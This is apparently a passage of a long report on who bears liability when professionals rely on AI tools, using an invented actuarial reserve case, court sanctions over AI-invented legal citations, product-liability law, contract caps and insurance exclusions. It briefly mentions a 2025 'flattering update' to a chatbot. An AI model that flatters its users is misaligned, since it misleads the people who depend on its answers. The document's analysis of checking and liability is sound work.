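| It took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| It took more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| The new model did as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

The respondents described their own companies from memory, and the survey didn't ask why they had switched. But a company cannot go back to the old model once the developer has retired it. Anthropic's 60 days are also tight for the third of companies that needed more than a month. If the vendor spends 45 days adapting its product, the actuary has about two weeks to test it.

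Some of the work of changing models is rewriting the instructions that engineers wrote to suit the old one. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Vendors that trained the old model further on their own examples have to repeat that training on the new one, as PayPal found. A claims vendor that tuned an OpenAI model on old claims would lose the tuned version when OpenAI retired the original, and after 6 January 2027 it could not tune a replacement with OpenAI, which is closing that service.

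Switching models can also change the terms on which a developer handles data. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. An insurer that had agreed to send medical notes to a model without this requirement would want to know before the vendor upgraded.

### Rerunning 500 old notes

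The actuary can find out whether the tool or the claims changed by running old notes through the new version. Last year the firm saved all 10,000 sets of notes with their flags. The actuary picks 500 sets at random and runs them through the updated tool. This test costs $250 to $2,500 at the prices of Lieberthal and colleagues' prototype. Because the notes are the same as last year, any consistent shift in the flags has to come from the tool.

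| | New version flags | New version doesn't flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Old version flagged** | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| **Old version didn't flag** | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| **Total** | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The tool flagged 12% of these notes last year and flags 9% of them now. Language models vary from run to run, so some flags would change even without an update. But then a changed note would be as likely to gain a flag as to lose one. Here 35 notes changed, and they split 25 to 10. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the notes that changed:

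(25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10) = 225 ÷ 35 ≈ 6.4

A value that large gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in a hundred. An exact calculation, which is better for small numbers, gives just under 0.02. The actuary can be fairly confident that the update changed the flags.

The pairing matters because if the actuary had compared 60 flags in 500 of last year's notes with 45 in 500 different notes from this year, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight. Soto Valero also recommends that companies run paired tests before accepting any upgrade.

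The 500 notes have to come from the whole file, both flagged and unflagged. If an actuary reran only the notes that the old version had flagged, some flags would disappear even if nothing had changed, because some had appeared by chance and the sample would contain no unflagged notes that could gain one.

The test is better at detecting a change than at measuring it. The true fall could plausibly be from 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points, or about $3 million to $21 million of reserve. The test would often miss a one-point fall, worth $4 million. It makes sense to run 500 notes whenever the vendor announces a change, and once a month in case there was an unannounced one. If the test finds a shift, the firm can rerun all 10,000 notes to measure the full difference. With a 5% threshold, monthly tests would give a false alarm roughly every 20 months. Following one up means reading about 35 files,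 which takes six hours.

Reading those 35 files also helps to settle which version is right. Last year about one flag in six was a false alarm, so about ten of the 60 flagged notes should not have been flagged. Even if the new version dropped all ten of those flags, the other 15 it dropped were probably on real lawsuits. The tool has therefore probably gone from flagging too many notes to flagging too few. The $236 million is about $4 million too low if the ten new flags are all mistakes, and about $12 million too low if they are all lawsuits that the old version missed.

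Last year's correction would then make the reserve less accurate, because a correction is valid only for the model version on which the actuary measured it. An actuary who again removed one flag in six out of habit would cut the 900 flags to 750 and the reserve to $230 million, at least $10 million too low.

### Which failures the actuary could have caught

A fair rule would hold the professional responsible for errors that a diligent person in that position could have caught at reasonable cost. Responsibility for other errors would fall on whoever could have caught them. The table applies this rule to the four failures as if the claims tool had depended on each system. The rule does not cover what the parties owe under a contract.

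| Failure | First explanation to customers | What a careful actuary could have done | Who should mainly bear an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | After 35 days | Rerun the files once the dates were public | The developer, until it published the dates |
| Changes to the product, 2026 | After 50 days, with a notice about one change at the time | Rerun saved notes before signing | The vendor, and the actuary who signed without a rerun |
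| Flattering update, 2025 | After 5 days | Keep signed work out of a consumer chatbot | The actuary |
| Withdrawal, 2026 | The same day | Have a tested fallback | The actuary's firm, for the cost of the fallback |

The misrouting is the clearest case for holding the developer responsible, because only Anthropic could see its servers. The paired test could have helped if the firm had mixed its 500 saved notes in with the real files, so that they were exposed to the same fault. In the worst hour, about 80 of them would have gone to the wrong servers. If eight came back with a different flag, all in the same direction, the test would have caught the fault (p of about 0.01). If they split five to three, it would not, but the effect on the reserve would also be small. In the early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the test would almost certainly have found nothing. Once the developer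 has published the dates, however, an actuary has no good excuse for not checking whether their files fall within them.

Responsibility for changes to the product is harder to assign. The vendor knows when it changes its instructions and can test them first, and it should answer for not disclosing a change. But the update would lower the reserve by $12 million, and a test costing at most $2,500 would very probably have revealed it. The actuary can't blame the vendor and claim to have been diligent. This is true even if the vendor tested the change in good faith and missed the problem, as Anthropic did, because the vendor's tests were not about reserves.

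Small practices could object that it's wasteful for 200 customers to run the same kind of test when the vendor could run it once. A vendor that followed Florida's rule for hurricane models and reported how much each change moved the results would save them most of that effort. Customers would still have to read the files that changed, and would want to run the test themselves now and then, since the vendor would be reporting on its own work.

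The withdrawal of Fable 5 put no wrong number in anyone's accounts, but it could have done so indirectly. An actuary with a reserve due on 30 June would have been under pressure to accept whatever model the vendor substituted, with no time to test it. If the firm had already tested a second model, it could have switched in a day. Otherwise, it could have gone back to a random sample of 600 files, with an uncertainty of $9.6 million either way. That estimate is worse than the tool would normally give, but the actuary would know how much worse and could say so in the report.

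## Who pays when reliance goes wrong

An insurer loses money from a reserve error through the decisions it makes while the error stands, so an $8 million error does not in itself cost the insurer $8 million. If the reserve is too high, the excess turns back into profit as the claims close.

Suppose the actuary signed last year's reserve at $248 million without reading any of the flagged files, and the correct figure was $240 million. The insurer then paid another company to take over all 10,000 claims. That company made its own estimate, but the insurer trusted the signed report and agreed to pay $2 million more than it would have with the correct figure. The insurer now wants that $2 million back. Who pays depends on what the signature commits the actuary to, whom the law lets the insurer sue, what the suppliers promised in their contracts, and whether anyone's insurance covers the loss.

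### What a signature commits the signer to

Courts have a longer record on AI errors in lawyers' work than in any other profession's. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited seven cases ChatGPT had invented. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026.

Judges punish the lawyer because the lawyer vouched for the brief. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a brief certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its arguments. The toolmaker certified nothing and is usually not a party to the case, so the judge can hold only the lawyer to that promise. The lawyer could also have prevented the error most easily, since looking up a case takes minutes.

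The American Bar Association took a similar position on ethics in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which is advisory. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, but they don't have to be experts. They need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. They also have to check the output, as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it.

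In the 2025 case *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented a client suing her insurer. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI to outline a ten-page brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. In a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal, he named the tools as Google Gemini and two products made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. The K&L Gates lawyers put the material into the brief without asking where it came from, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

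The court had appointed a retired judge as special master to handle a dispute over documents. He noticed the two missing cases and asked the lawyers about them. They removed those two and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors, again without mentioning AI. In an order published by the federal court for central California (C.D. Cal., 2025), he struck the briefs, denied the client the documents she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. About $26,100 of that was for his own fees, and $5,000 went towards the other side's costs of nearly $25,000.

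The order doesn't establish which of the three tools invented which citation, and it didn't need to. The special master thought no competent lawyer should hand legal research and drafting over to AI, and that not checking the result made it worse. That is stricter than Opinion 512, which accepts AI drafting if the lawyer verifies it. He also criticised the first lawyer for putting his colleagues at risk by not telling them how he had made the outline. The same criticism would apply to an actuary who passed the flags to a colleague as if staff had read the files.

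Other lawyers have had similar trouble with specialist products. One told a staff member to upload court documents to CoCounsel for a first draft, and the court found three quotations that did not appear in the real cases cited, according to EDRM's *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?*. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026). Paying for a better tool may reduce the checking a lawyer has to do, but it doesn't eliminate it.

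Not knowing that AI tools invent citations is no excuse either. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an unchecked AI-drafted brief and not being forthcoming about it afterwards. The judges pointed to years of news stories and training courses about invented citations, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle Stopping Attorneys from Citing Fake AI Generated Content*. Another federal court ordered a lawyer to pay $3,000 and to certify in every later filing in the case that she had personally verified the citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026).

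Most of these sums are small, but an Illinois court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 over 14 misrepresented legal points in a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority. A New York judge who had already ended a case over false AI citations made the lawyer pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Courts can also punish lawyers without fining them. A federal judge publicly reprimanded a government lawyer, who had already suffered professionally, for a brief with fabricated quotations (Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*).

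Judges sometimes treat lawyers who sign the same filing differently, and may be more lenient with one who joined late. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules over one brief but sanctioned only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

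None of this money goes to the client. In *Lacey*, the client did not have to pay any of the $31,100, but she lost the documents because of her lawyers' mistake. Similarly, an actuary's professional body can discipline a member but cannot make the firm repay $2 million, so the insurer has to sue for it.

### Proving that the actuary was careless

The insurer would sue the actuary's firm for breach of contract, negligence, or both. To prove negligence, the insurer has to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the work fell below what a reasonably careful actuary would have done, and that this caused the loss. An actuary who took proper care is not liable for being wrong.

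Under **strict liability**, the injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The maker is then liable even if it was careful. American and British courts generally apply strict liability to goods such as cars and ladders, and negligence to professional services. So if a faulty scanner harms a patient, its manufacturer may owe compensation even if the doctor who used it did nothing wrong.

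In the invented case, the actuary's carelessness is easy to show. Reading 30 flagged files takes five hours, or $2,500 at $500 an hour. Since one flagged file in six was a false alarm, there was a more than 99% chance that reading 30 would have revealed at least one false alarm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. By that test, reading the files was worth the cost if the chance of a preventable $2 million loss was more than one in 800.

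The firm could still dispute the amount. It might argue that the other company would have insisted on the higher price anyway, or that the insurer should have looked at its own claim files before agreeing. An actuary who had read the files, corrected for the false alarms and described the remaining uncertainty in the report would have a much better defence against a claim over an error the sample missed.

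The company that took over the claims might also want to sue if it relied on the same report and the reserve turned out to be too low, but it has no contract with the actuary. Many American courts hold a professional liable for careless information only to the client and to a limited group of people the professional intended the report for or knew the client would give it to. Naming the intended users therefore affects who can claim, and an actuary who knows that a buyer will receive the report may be liable to the buyer as well.

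### Suing the vendor or the developer

The insurer may prefer to sue the vendor or the developer, especially if the actuary's firm is small, but has no contract with either. In most American states, someone who has lost only money cannot sue a stranger for ordinary negligence, with exceptions such as careless or dishonest statements. If the vendor had told the insurer directly that its flags were accurate enough for reserves, the insurer might have a claim. A claim against the developer would be hard to bring because the developer made no statement about reserves.

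People injured by a tool have more options, especially in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 7(2), under which a court deciding whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after its maker has put it on the market.

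The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A patient injured by faulty hospital software could therefore, in principle, claim against both the vendor and the developer of the model inside it, and no contract can take that claim away. If the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective, which helps a patient who can't inspect a closed model.

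The insurer can't claim under the directive. Only individuals can, for death, injury, or damage to their property or data, but not for a purely financial loss. The directive doesn't cover services, so claims against a doctor who relied on the software would still fall under national law, usually as negligence. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

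Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The actuary, the vendor and the developer could each still argue that one of the others was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The law is therefore most useful against a company that blames only the AI. Air Canada did this after its chatbot promised a customer a discount, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024.

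*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers make with its software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, not the employers that used its screening tools, alleging that they rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

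The agent theory rests on discrimination statutes, so it wouldn't help the insurer, but courts may extend its reasoning to other areas of law. A vendor whose software rejects people is in a weaker position than one whose software only flags files for a professional to check and decide. If the insurer's staff used the claims tool to decide which injured people to pay, a claimant could argue that the vendor had taken over part of the insurer's job.

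In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The judges regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, a security expert who supports the ruling, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He seems unsure whether the ruling will survive.

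Google develops the model, builds the product and publishes the answers, so the court did not have to divide responsibility among separate companies. In the invented case, by contrast, the actuary's firm published the result. The defence that users can check the output is also stronger when the user is a professional whom the client pays to check it. A vendor can fairly expect an actuary to do so, unless it refuses to disclose the information the actuary would need.

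| Rule or case | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the insurer's $2 million claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | None, because the insurer is a company and lost only money |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody can blame the model's autonomy, but defendants can blame each other |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Judge allowed the agent theory in 2024 and a group claim over age in 2025, without deciding whether the software discriminated | None directly, because it rests on discrimination law |
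| German ruling on Google's summaries | Decided in June 2026, and possibly not the last word | Supports holding a firm to what it publishes |

Governments can sue developers without having a contract with them. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had made misleading public statements about safety. The case concerns alleged cyberattacks, and a business that had relied on a wrong answer would receive nothing from it. Proposals in the United States to give developers immunity if they disclose enough would make private claims even harder.

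### What the contracts let the firm pass on

The actuary's firm can try to recover the $2 million from the vendor. Suppose it pays $120,000 a year for the claims tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The most it can recover is:

$120,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 6%

The firm bears the other $1.88 million. It would recover the 6% ($120,000) only if it could show that the vendor broke a promise, and the contract may not promise accuracy. If the firm thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning, the claim is worth about $30,000 before legal fees. Many software contracts also exclude indirect losses, and a vendor could argue that this exclusion covers a loss from a bad price in a deal it knew nothing about.

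The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 generally limited each company's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, which is a normal cap. Neither company warranted that its service's answers would be correct, and both made customers responsible for evaluating the output, including through human review where appropriate. Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel and Westlaw, has had similar general terms that make customers responsible for reviewing what they produce with its products. A law firm fined over a fake citation from one of these tools would probably struggle to recover the fine from the vendor.

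OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all offered to defend business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. This indemnity is valuable, but it doesn't cover errors such as a model misreading a note about a lawyer. A customer can also lose the protection by, for example, switching off safety features or knowingly copying protected work. Tankersley and Johnston (2026), in *AI Liability for Accounting Firms*, warn accountants that AI indemnification "is not a blanket guarantee" and advise them to preserve evidence.

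Developers' usage policies add conditions on professional work. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars customers from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic has required qualified human review for some uses in law, health care and insurance, though since September 2025 only where the output goes to consumers. These are sensible safety rules, but they also strengthen the vendor's position in a dispute, because it can point to the professional whose involvement the developer required.

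Each company in the chain can be left with losses it cannot recover from its supplier. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers who each pay it $120,000 a year, and it pays a tenth of that income to the model's developer. A fault in the model costs every customer $2 million, and both contracts cap liability at one year's fees. Each customer could then recover at most $120,000 from the vendor. The vendor could owe its customers $24 million in total and recover at most $2.4 million of that from the developer.

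| Party | Yearly fees received | Most it would finally bear | Share of the $400 million loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | $2.4 million from the vendor | $2.4 million | 0.6% |
| Vendor | $24 million from its customers | $21.6 million | 5.4% |
| The 200 firms, their insurers and their clients | | $376 million | 94% |

The developer has the most control over the fault and bears the smallest share of the cost. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that charges a few cents to read a file can't also insure a $2 million decision based on it without raising its price for everybody. But capping the developer's liability removes most of its incentive to prevent errors that it could fix for far less than they cost everyone else. A cap tied to fees has the same weakness as Deloitte's partial refund in Australia, since both depend on the price of the work and not on the harm.

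A larger customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap. A cap of ten times the yearly fees would raise the possible recovery to $1.2 million, or 60% of the loss. A small actuarial practice probably won't get that, but it could ask for specific promises, such as notice before the vendor changes its instructions. A breach of such a promise is much easier to prove than a general complaint that the tool was inaccurate.

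The firm can also limit what it owes its own client. Consulting actuaries often put a cap in the engagement letter, so the insurer might have agreed to recover no more than $1 million. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, however, lawyers can't limit their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has its own independent lawyer.

### Whether the firm's insurance pays

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover, is meant for this kind of claim. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that seven of 13 insurers of American lawyers had seen an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. In earlier surveys, underwriters had worried about AI but had not seen claims.

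The survey doesn't show how many claims there were or what they cost, and it covers only 13 insurers of one profession. Another survey that Snape cites found that the share of legal professionals who use generative AI at work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, so claims would probably have risen even if each use were no riskier than before. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for actuaries, whose errors take longer to appear.

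Insurers have responded in different ways. Many policies don't mention AI. These probably cover careless use of AI as they would any other carelessness, though the insurer may dispute that. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market split on coverage, with no clear standard. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies, and most clients had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

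Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to help insurers price AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She also says, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. She has an interest in the problem looking large, but her point about controls makes sense, since a strong password policy doesn't prevent an AI system from misreading a claim note.

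Cover depends heavily on how an exclusion is worded. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so the exclusions wouldn't affect a claim over the reserve. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and other liability policies, which applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. An actuary with that exclusion could lose cover for the whole $2 million claim. The firm might even have to argue with its insurer over an ordinary arithmetic mistake if an AI tool had been used on the same report.

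AI exclusions can affect actuaries' past work, because E&O policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake happened. If a client complains in 2029 about a reserve signed in 2025, the 2029 policy applies, including any AI exclusion added since 2025. A firm that learns of a possible error should tell its E&O insurer before the next renewal, because many policies then treat a later claim as if it had been made under the current policy.

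Suppose the firm's policy has a $100,000 deductible, and the firm could pay at most $500,000 of its own money before closing down. The vendor pays its full $120,000 in each case below, and the firm's insurer keeps that money when the policy covers the claim.

| Situation | Vendor | Firm's insurer | Firm | Client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy covers AI | $120,000 | $1.78 million | $100,000 | Nothing |
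| The policy covers AI, and the engagement letter caps the firm's liability at $1 million | $120,000 | $780,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| The policy excludes AI | $120,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | $1.38 million |

With the exclusion, the actuary is still fully responsible in law, but the client still loses $1.38 million. A client can recover only as much as the firm and its insurance can pay, so a client who asks whether the firm uses AI should also ask whether its insurance covers that use.

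Insurers have to worry about many claims arriving at once as well as the size of each claim. Suppose an insurer covers 200 actuarial firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $2 million AI claim. The insurer will pay an average of $4 million a year. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, it will pay more than $14 million only about one year in a thousand. If all 200 firms use the same model and a fault affects them together, it has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $400 million. The average is the same, but few insurers could afford the bad year. Policyholders who use different models and keep their own checks are easier to insure.

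That gives insurers a reason to reward checking as well as to exclude AI from cover. *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026) reports that insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when setting its premium and terms. *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* (Snape, 2026) describes how the state's new limits on automated employment decisions are leading insurers that cover employers to look at vendor contracts and human oversight. A discount for firms that check a sample of unflagged files would probably encourage more checking than further professional guidance would.

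### Finding the supplier

An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the firm's right to recover money from whoever caused the loss. The insurer has to know which company supplied the model to use that right. Public records of AI incidents are little help with this.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared them with American companies' filings to investors. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. Their main analysis counts only the companies that provided or used the AI system. When they also counted upstream suppliers, such as the developer of a general-purpose model inside another company's product, they could add only 53 incidents, most of which came through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA.

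That is an increase of just under 3%, not the share of incidents with an identifiable supplier, which the study doesn't report. The figure leaves out suppliers that didn't file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the team couldn't test some upstream links. In many other incidents the developer sold the product itself, so there was no separate supplier to find. Still, the team found the 53 among the 7,100 incidents it had previously been unable to match, which suggests that reports seldom link a failure to a listed company's component.

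The databases often don't name any company. Of the 3,828 incidents involving misuse, such as scams and deepfakes, 1,706 had no named provider or user of the AI. Of the 1,901 matched incidents, the company involved reported only 33, or 1.7%. The databases depend on news coverage, so they would probably miss an error such as a reserve that is $8 million too high.

Because the actuary's firm has a contract with the vendor, it can get a better record than the public one at little cost. It can require the vendor to state, for each batch of files, which developer's model and version processed it and through which cloud service. Without that record, the firm may be unable to show that a fault the developer later admits caused its loss. Since the vendor's liability is capped at $120,000, the firm would need the record mainly to defend itself, by showing its insurer and its client what it knew about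 the tool on the day the actuary signed.

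## How the duty of care could be divided

Liability rules determine who pays for a loss, which also affects how hard people try to prevent future losses. Developers have little reason to test their models for other people's uses if they never pay, and professionals who never pay have little reason to check the output. Lawmakers could divide the duty differently from how contracts divide it today, and bills before Congress would shift it in opposite directions.

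Economists compare such rules by the care that each one leads people to take. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) looks for the rule that minimizes the total cost of precautions and expected accident losses. He often uses the example of a driver and a cyclist, who can each do something to avoid a collision. Similarly, a model's developer and the professional who uses the model can each do something to prevent harm.

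### Two precautions and one loss

Suppose a firm uses a language model for work in which one kind of mistake has a 10% chance of happening this year and would cost the client $1 million. The developer could spend $20,000 testing how its model handles this kind of text and correcting the problems it finds, which would halve the chance. The professional could spend $15,000 checking the output, which would halve it again. The example leaves out a vendor to keep the arithmetic short.

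| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Professional only | $15,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Both | $35,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $60,000 |

The total is lowest when both the professional and the developer act. Shavell points out that giving the whole job to whoever can do it more cheaply, the "least-cost avoider", works only for accidents that either party could prevent entirely. The professional is the least-cost avoider here, but neither party can prevent the accidents entirely. After the professional has checked, the developer can still remove $25,000 of expected loss by spending $20,000.

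Now suppose that both parties know these figures, can afford to pay and care only about their own costs.

If the professional bears every loss, the developer has no reason to spend anything on preventing them. The professional spends $15,000 to avoid $50,000 of expected loss, and the total cost, including the expected loss that remains, is $65,000. If the developer bears every loss, it spends $20,000 and the professional doesn't check, so the total is $70,000.

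An equal split does no better. The developer decides first, because it tests the model before anyone uses it. If it spends the $20,000, a check would save the professional only $12,500, half of the check's $25,000 benefit, so the professional won't pay $15,000 for one. The developer's costs would then be $45,000. If the developer does nothing, a check saves the professional $25,000, so the professional does one, and the developer's costs are only $25,000. The developer therefore leaves the work to the professional.

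No other split of the loss gives both parties enough reason to take care either, because the shares they would need to bear add up to more than 100%. If the professional checks, the developer has to bear more than 80% of the loss before its own care is worth $20,000. If the developer takes care, the professional has to bear more than 60% before a check is worth $15,000.

A rule can avoid this problem by making the developer pay for the whole loss unless it met a standard of care, in which case the professional bears the loss. The developer then spends $20,000 to meet the standard and avoid paying at least $50,000, and the professional, who bears the remaining loss, spends $15,000 to save $25,000. A rule that makes the developer pay for every loss unless the professional failed to check also works.

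| Rule | Who takes care | Developer's expected cost | Professional's expected cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional bears every loss | Professional | $0 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Developer bears every loss | Developer | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Equal split | Professional | $25,000 | $40,000 | $65,000 |
| Developer pays unless it met the standard | Both | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
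| Developer pays unless the professional failed to check | Both | $45,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

### What a court can see

The two rules that lead both parties to act require a court to find out different things. To apply a standard to the developer, the court has to judge the company's internal testing. To apply one to the professional, it looks at the professional's own records, which for an actuary would list the files they read. In either case the court also has to consider what the other party could have done, so judging the professional is less simple than it seems. For example, Shavell suggests that most people wouldn't expect cyclists to ride slowly enough to stop whenever a car door opens, because the person in the car can easily look first.

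Courts cannot observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. A driver who pays only if a court finds negligence has no legal reason to look more often, while one who pays for every collision does. Similarly, a developer judged by its test reports will produce them, but one that pays for the errors a professional's proper check misses also has a reason to follow up odd results that nobody else knows about. But a professional who avoids liability after any proper-looking check has no financial reason to read attentively. The developer's hidden care matters more for faults that only the developer could see, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests, while the professional's attention probably matters more for loosely worded claim notes.

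The arithmetic also assumes that the professional could pay $1 million. Suppose the developer has met its standard and the professional's firm could pay at most $500,000 before going out of business. Checking would then save the firm only $12,500 in expected payments, so it would skip the $15,000 check. Insurance can weaken the incentive further. With a $100,000 deductible, the check would save the firm only $2,500. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that insured people still take proper care if the insurer can observe it and set the premium accordingly. Here, the premium would be about $22,500 lower for firms that check.

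### What prices and contracts could fix

The parties could sometimes correct a bad rule themselves, without a new law. If the professional bears every loss, for example, the professional could offer the developer an extra $22,000 to do the $20,000 of testing. The professional would save $25,000 in expected losses and so gain $3,000, and the developer would gain $2,000.

But the professional can't see whether the developer did the testing. If the professional thinks there is only a 70% chance that it did, the promise is worth $17,500, which is less than the testing costs, so there is no deal unless the professional is at least 80% sure. A careful developer that can't prove its care therefore can't charge for it. Shavell makes the general point that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, they pay less for risky products and the maker takes proper care even without liability, but few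 customers know that much about a language model.

A warranty could solve this, because a developer that promises to pay for losses doesn't have to prove anything. But the warranty would have to cover more than 80% of the loss to make the developer's own testing worthwhile, which would leave the professional with too little at stake to check. So the warranty would need to lapse if the professional skipped the check, as a car warranty can if the owner skips a service. The large developers' standard terms don't offer such a warranty, perhaps because one fault could leave a developer owing all its customers at once.

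The example also assigns the full $20,000 cost of testing to one customer. If the same testing protected 200 firms with the same risk, it would remove $5 million of expected losses, and the developer would find the testing worthwhile if it bore more than 0.4% of those losses. The firms could also split the cost at $100 each, but each would be better off letting the other 199 pay. This is a strong argument for putting a legal duty on developers, at least for tests that are useful to many customers, but a weaker one for a test that only reserving actuaries need.

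### Rules that bind only the downstream company

Regulators might prefer to set safety rules only for the companies that adapt models to particular uses, and not for the developers, since the adapting companies know what the uses are. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make products less safe.

In the simplest model, a developer brings a product up to some level of safety, and a specialist company then makes it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally and have the same costs, the developer brings the product's safety to 0.25 on the model's scale, and the specialist raises it to 0.5.

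Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can then do nothing, knowing that the specialist has to reach 0.49 alone. Revenue hardly changes, the developer's costs fall to zero, and its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

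A lower minimum can reduce safety more. With the same costs and an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop investing, so a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer keeps investing and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone lowers safety. In a simulation with three specialists and products that vary in both safety and performance, such a rule made two of the three products less safe.

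Rules on both companies can increase safety and profits. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist a level of 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without the rules, each company would like the other to invest more in safety but can't count on it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

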